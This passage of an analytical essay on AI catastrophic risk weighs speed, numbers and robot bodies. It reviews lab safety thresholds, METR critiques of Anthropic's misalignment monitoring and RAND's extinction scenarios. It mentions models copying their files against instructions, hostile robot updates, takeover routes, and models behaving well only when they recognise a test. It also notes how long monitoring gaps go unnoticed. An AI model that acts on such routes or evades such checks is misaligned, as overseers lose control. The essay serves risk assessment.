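Even in the strict version of the case, the robots would not be much like a human nation because they can be copied and share values, so an assessor can't simply look up how countries of 50 million people have behaved. The case is still useful because it narrows the possible causes of any remaining danger to numbers, skill and similarity. The assessor can then add a version in which many developers train the robots separately, by different methods. If that version seems much safer, the danger came mostly from the robots being alike, and governments could reduce it by buying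 AI from several suppliers whose models don't have a common origin.

Another objection is that nobody is building human-speed, embodied AI. Companies sell fast models, and robot makers are adding connections to data centers, not removing them. A strict version of the case may never exist, so assessors will have to reason about it without observing it, and their conclusions will be less certain.

Something close to the human-speed, embodied case might arise by accident. Many robots may think at about human pace because it is cheaper. RAND, a research organization known for its work on national security, warns that a single software update could turn millions of robots into bodies for AI-enabled adversaries. A hostile update would then create the embodied population described in this case from machines that people bought for other reasons. RAND also thinks that robots' benefits will outweigh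 their risks in most settings, and that existing good practice for securing connected machines could reduce the risks if people followed it.

The third objection is that talk of geniuses and countries makes readers assume that AI has human motives. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* complains that many of the most alarming claims use such language. Its writers made their careers in environmental debates and claim no special knowledge of AI. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition, but they accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Economic disruption and the two kinds of misuse would still belong on Amodei's list of risks even if AI had no motives.

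The objection matters more for hostile goals. Amodei would reply that some of the resemblance is real, since models learn from vast amounts of human writing and pick up humanlike motivations from it. But some of his own examples are not very human. He suggests that a model might conclude it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players, meaning humanity.

The comparison can also make AI look safer than it is. Fifty million people would include parents, cowards and people who wanted a quiet life, and readers may unconsciously count on them to hold the others back. Assessors can avoid some of this by describing behavior instead of motives. For example, they can test whether a model copied its files after being told not to, but saying that it "wants to escape" is an interpretation.

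### Research speed as a warning sign

The safety rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind directly address one kind of speed, the pace of AI research. Each company has a threshold for AI that speeds up or automates this research, and reaching it is supposed to lead to closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards.

Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as an early sign that models could automate research in other fields, because AI research is the field the company understands best. In February 2026 it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed with that conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR relied partly on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and partly on the absence of any reports that the model had automated an important field.

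By the summer the margin was smaller. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a post that Zvi quotes, Cotra thinks Anthropic has passed the point its rules call "dramatic acceleration". According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol falls short of it. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon remains below that company's thresholds.

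These thresholds measure how quickly research advances in calendar time, not how fast each copy of a model thinks. A company could reach the same threshold by making each copy faster or by running many more copies, but the dangers differ. A misbehaving copy that thinks at human speed leaves people as much time to react as a human employee would, although there may be far too many copies to watch. The thresholds help assessors judge how soon better models will arrive, but are much less useful for judging how much one copy could do before anyone stopped it.

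They also provide little evidence about a model's physical abilities. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so a model might transform it without being able to run a chemistry laboratory. This is an advantage for early warning, because the warning should come before the physical danger does.

Better research could make AI more intelligent as well as more numerous, and the human-speed, embodied case doesn't cover that possibility because it holds skill at the level of Amodei's geniuses. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra's expectation that AI systems emerging from this feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". AI much more capable than those geniuses could be dangerous at any speed, and an assessor who had studied only speed and bodies would miss that risk.

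### Reversible harm and slow discovery

How fast a copy acts matters more in another part of Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, distinguishes threats that people can reverse from those they can't. It also distinguishes monitoring after a model has acted from measures that block an action, such as restricted test environments and reviews of code changes. Monitoring after the fact may be enough if a model inserts a flaw into a program, because someone can remove the flaw later, but it doesn't help if the model has already sent a copy of itself to a stranger's computer. Developers therefore have to rely more on blocking measures when a model acts faster.

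Anthropic thinks harm from misalignment is likely to be mitigated if it knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in certain situations. It considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does, but it also thinks such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

People may take much longer to respond than assessors hope. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's review of that report, Anthropic disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. A model running at 100 times human speed could do about 92 years of thinking in that time, but even a patient human attacker could do a great deal. When a gap goes unnoticed for that long, finding it sooner helps more than slowing AI to human speed.

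The companies also report at intervals, with Anthropic publishing a risk report every three to six months. If the length of task that models can complete (their time horizon) keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow between 1.8-fold and 3.2-fold between reports. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rules Anthropic reports under describe a plan and contain no real commitments.

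### METR's review of the risk from misalignment

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give the clearest outside judgment on hostile goals in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right for the models of July 2026, but mainly because those models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well.

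They said Anthropic's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before the company gave METR staff closer access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

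Their reason for agreeing matters because the human-speed, embodied case assumes AI as capable as Amodei's geniuses. If present models are safe mainly because they aren't yet capable enough to be dangerous, that safety disappears once the assessor assumes genius-level skill, even if every copy thinks at human speed and has a robot body. Human speed and embodiment would then have to provide the protection that lack of skill provides now, and nobody has tested whether they could.

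### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's May 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* looked much more closely at the physical world. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

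The team thinks that even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, the radiation and the cold that followed. Disease was a more plausible cause of extinction. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of germs could come closer to killing everyone, but AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

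From these scenarios the team drew four requirements, all of which AI would have to meet. The study doesn't sort them by speed and embodiment, but the rest of the debate suggests how to do so:

| What AI would need | Would fast thought help? | Would it need bodies? |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | No | No |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Yes, for breaking into them | Not if it can run them over a network |
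| People who help it and hide what it is doing for long enough | Somewhat, in choosing and persuading them | No, though robots would reduce the number of helpers |
| The ability to carry on without people | Only a little, since building machines takes time | Yes |

Speed would make the least difference in the greenhouse gas scenario, which requires years of industrial production and concealment from international monitors. A slow mind would wait about as long as a fast one. The last requirement is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficiency and is the strongest support in any of these assessments for the view that bodies matter.

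The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to reduce such risks, replied that an AI that had already taken control could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. The AI wouldn't need advanced technology, as past genocides show, and it would have no reason to hurry. This is a good argument that extinction could follow a takeover at human speed or slower. The argument doesn't fully address the last requirement, because the AI would eventually have to manage without its remaining helpers. But an AI firmly in control could keep them alive until its robots were ready.

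RAND's study leaves most of the takeover question open because RAND deliberately chose a demanding threshold, human extinction. An AI system could rule billions of people without being able to kill the last few thousand.

### Measurements that would separate the causes

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Researchers have proposed deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help as candidates. A model could show all three at any speed, and only replication has much to do with how many copies of the model exist or whether they have bodies.

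For speed, the most useful quantity is how long an attack takes compared with how long people take to stop it. Let $T$ be the thinking that the attack requires, measured in human time, $s$ the AI's speed relative to a person, and $w$ the time it spends waiting for the physical world. If people need a time $r$ to notice and respond, they can stop the attack when

$$\frac{T}{s} + w > r.$$

If an attack takes 1,000 hours of thinking, with the waiting on top, the total comes to:

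| Waiting time | At human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in some network attacks | 42 days | 10 hours |
| 30 days | 72 days | 30 days |
| 5 years | 5.1 years | 5 years |

If people can respond within two weeks, speed changes the outcome only in the top row. If they take eleven months, the first two attacks succeed at either speed. A company could estimate $r$ by planting harmless signs of misbehavior in its systems and timing how long staff take to find and act on them. It could estimate $T$ and $w$ from exercises in which people or models carry out the same task in a sealed environment. The formula leaves out one benefit of speed: an AI with time to spare might find a plan with less waiting.

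To separate speed from numbers, evaluators could give one group of researchers a single copy of a model at ten times its normal pace, and another group ten copies at the normal pace. Both groups would get the same total output. Repeating this with different speeds and numbers of copies would let the evaluators fit

$$\log Y = a + \sigma \log s + \lambda \log n,$$

where $Y$ is how much the group achieves, $n$ is the number of copies, and $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ measure how much speed and numbers contribute. The value of $\lambda$ would help to show whether a speed cap would slow AI research or accelerate it. The experiment should include fraud and persuasion as well as research, because extra copies probably help much more there.

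Published time horizons can't replace such a test because they leave out the model's own working time. Evaluators could easily publish that time and the number of copies used alongside the horizon.

The danger from large numbers of AI systems depends partly on whether different models misbehave in the same situations. Suppose two companies' models each misbehave in 2% of test situations. If their failures were unrelated, both would misbehave in the same situation only 0.04% of the time. If evaluators found that both did so 1% of the time, the overlap would be 25 times the rate expected by chance, and one company's model would be a poor guard against the other's. Evaluators would need to allow for the overlap that arises because some situations are harder for any model. Models that recognize a test and behave well during it could also hide the overlap.

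The simplest figures for robots are how many hours they work between visits from a human technician and how many of them would accept a remote update that changed their behavior. Robot makers have both numbers and could report them to regulators.

It is harder to measure how much an AI system can do through people. Evaluators could give a model a budget and a harmless physical job, such as assembling and delivering a piece of equipment, and let it hire anyone to do the work. They would record how long the job took, how much of that time the model spent waiting, and how many workers asked who was paying them. Halfway through, they would tell the workers that their employer was an AI system and count how many quit.
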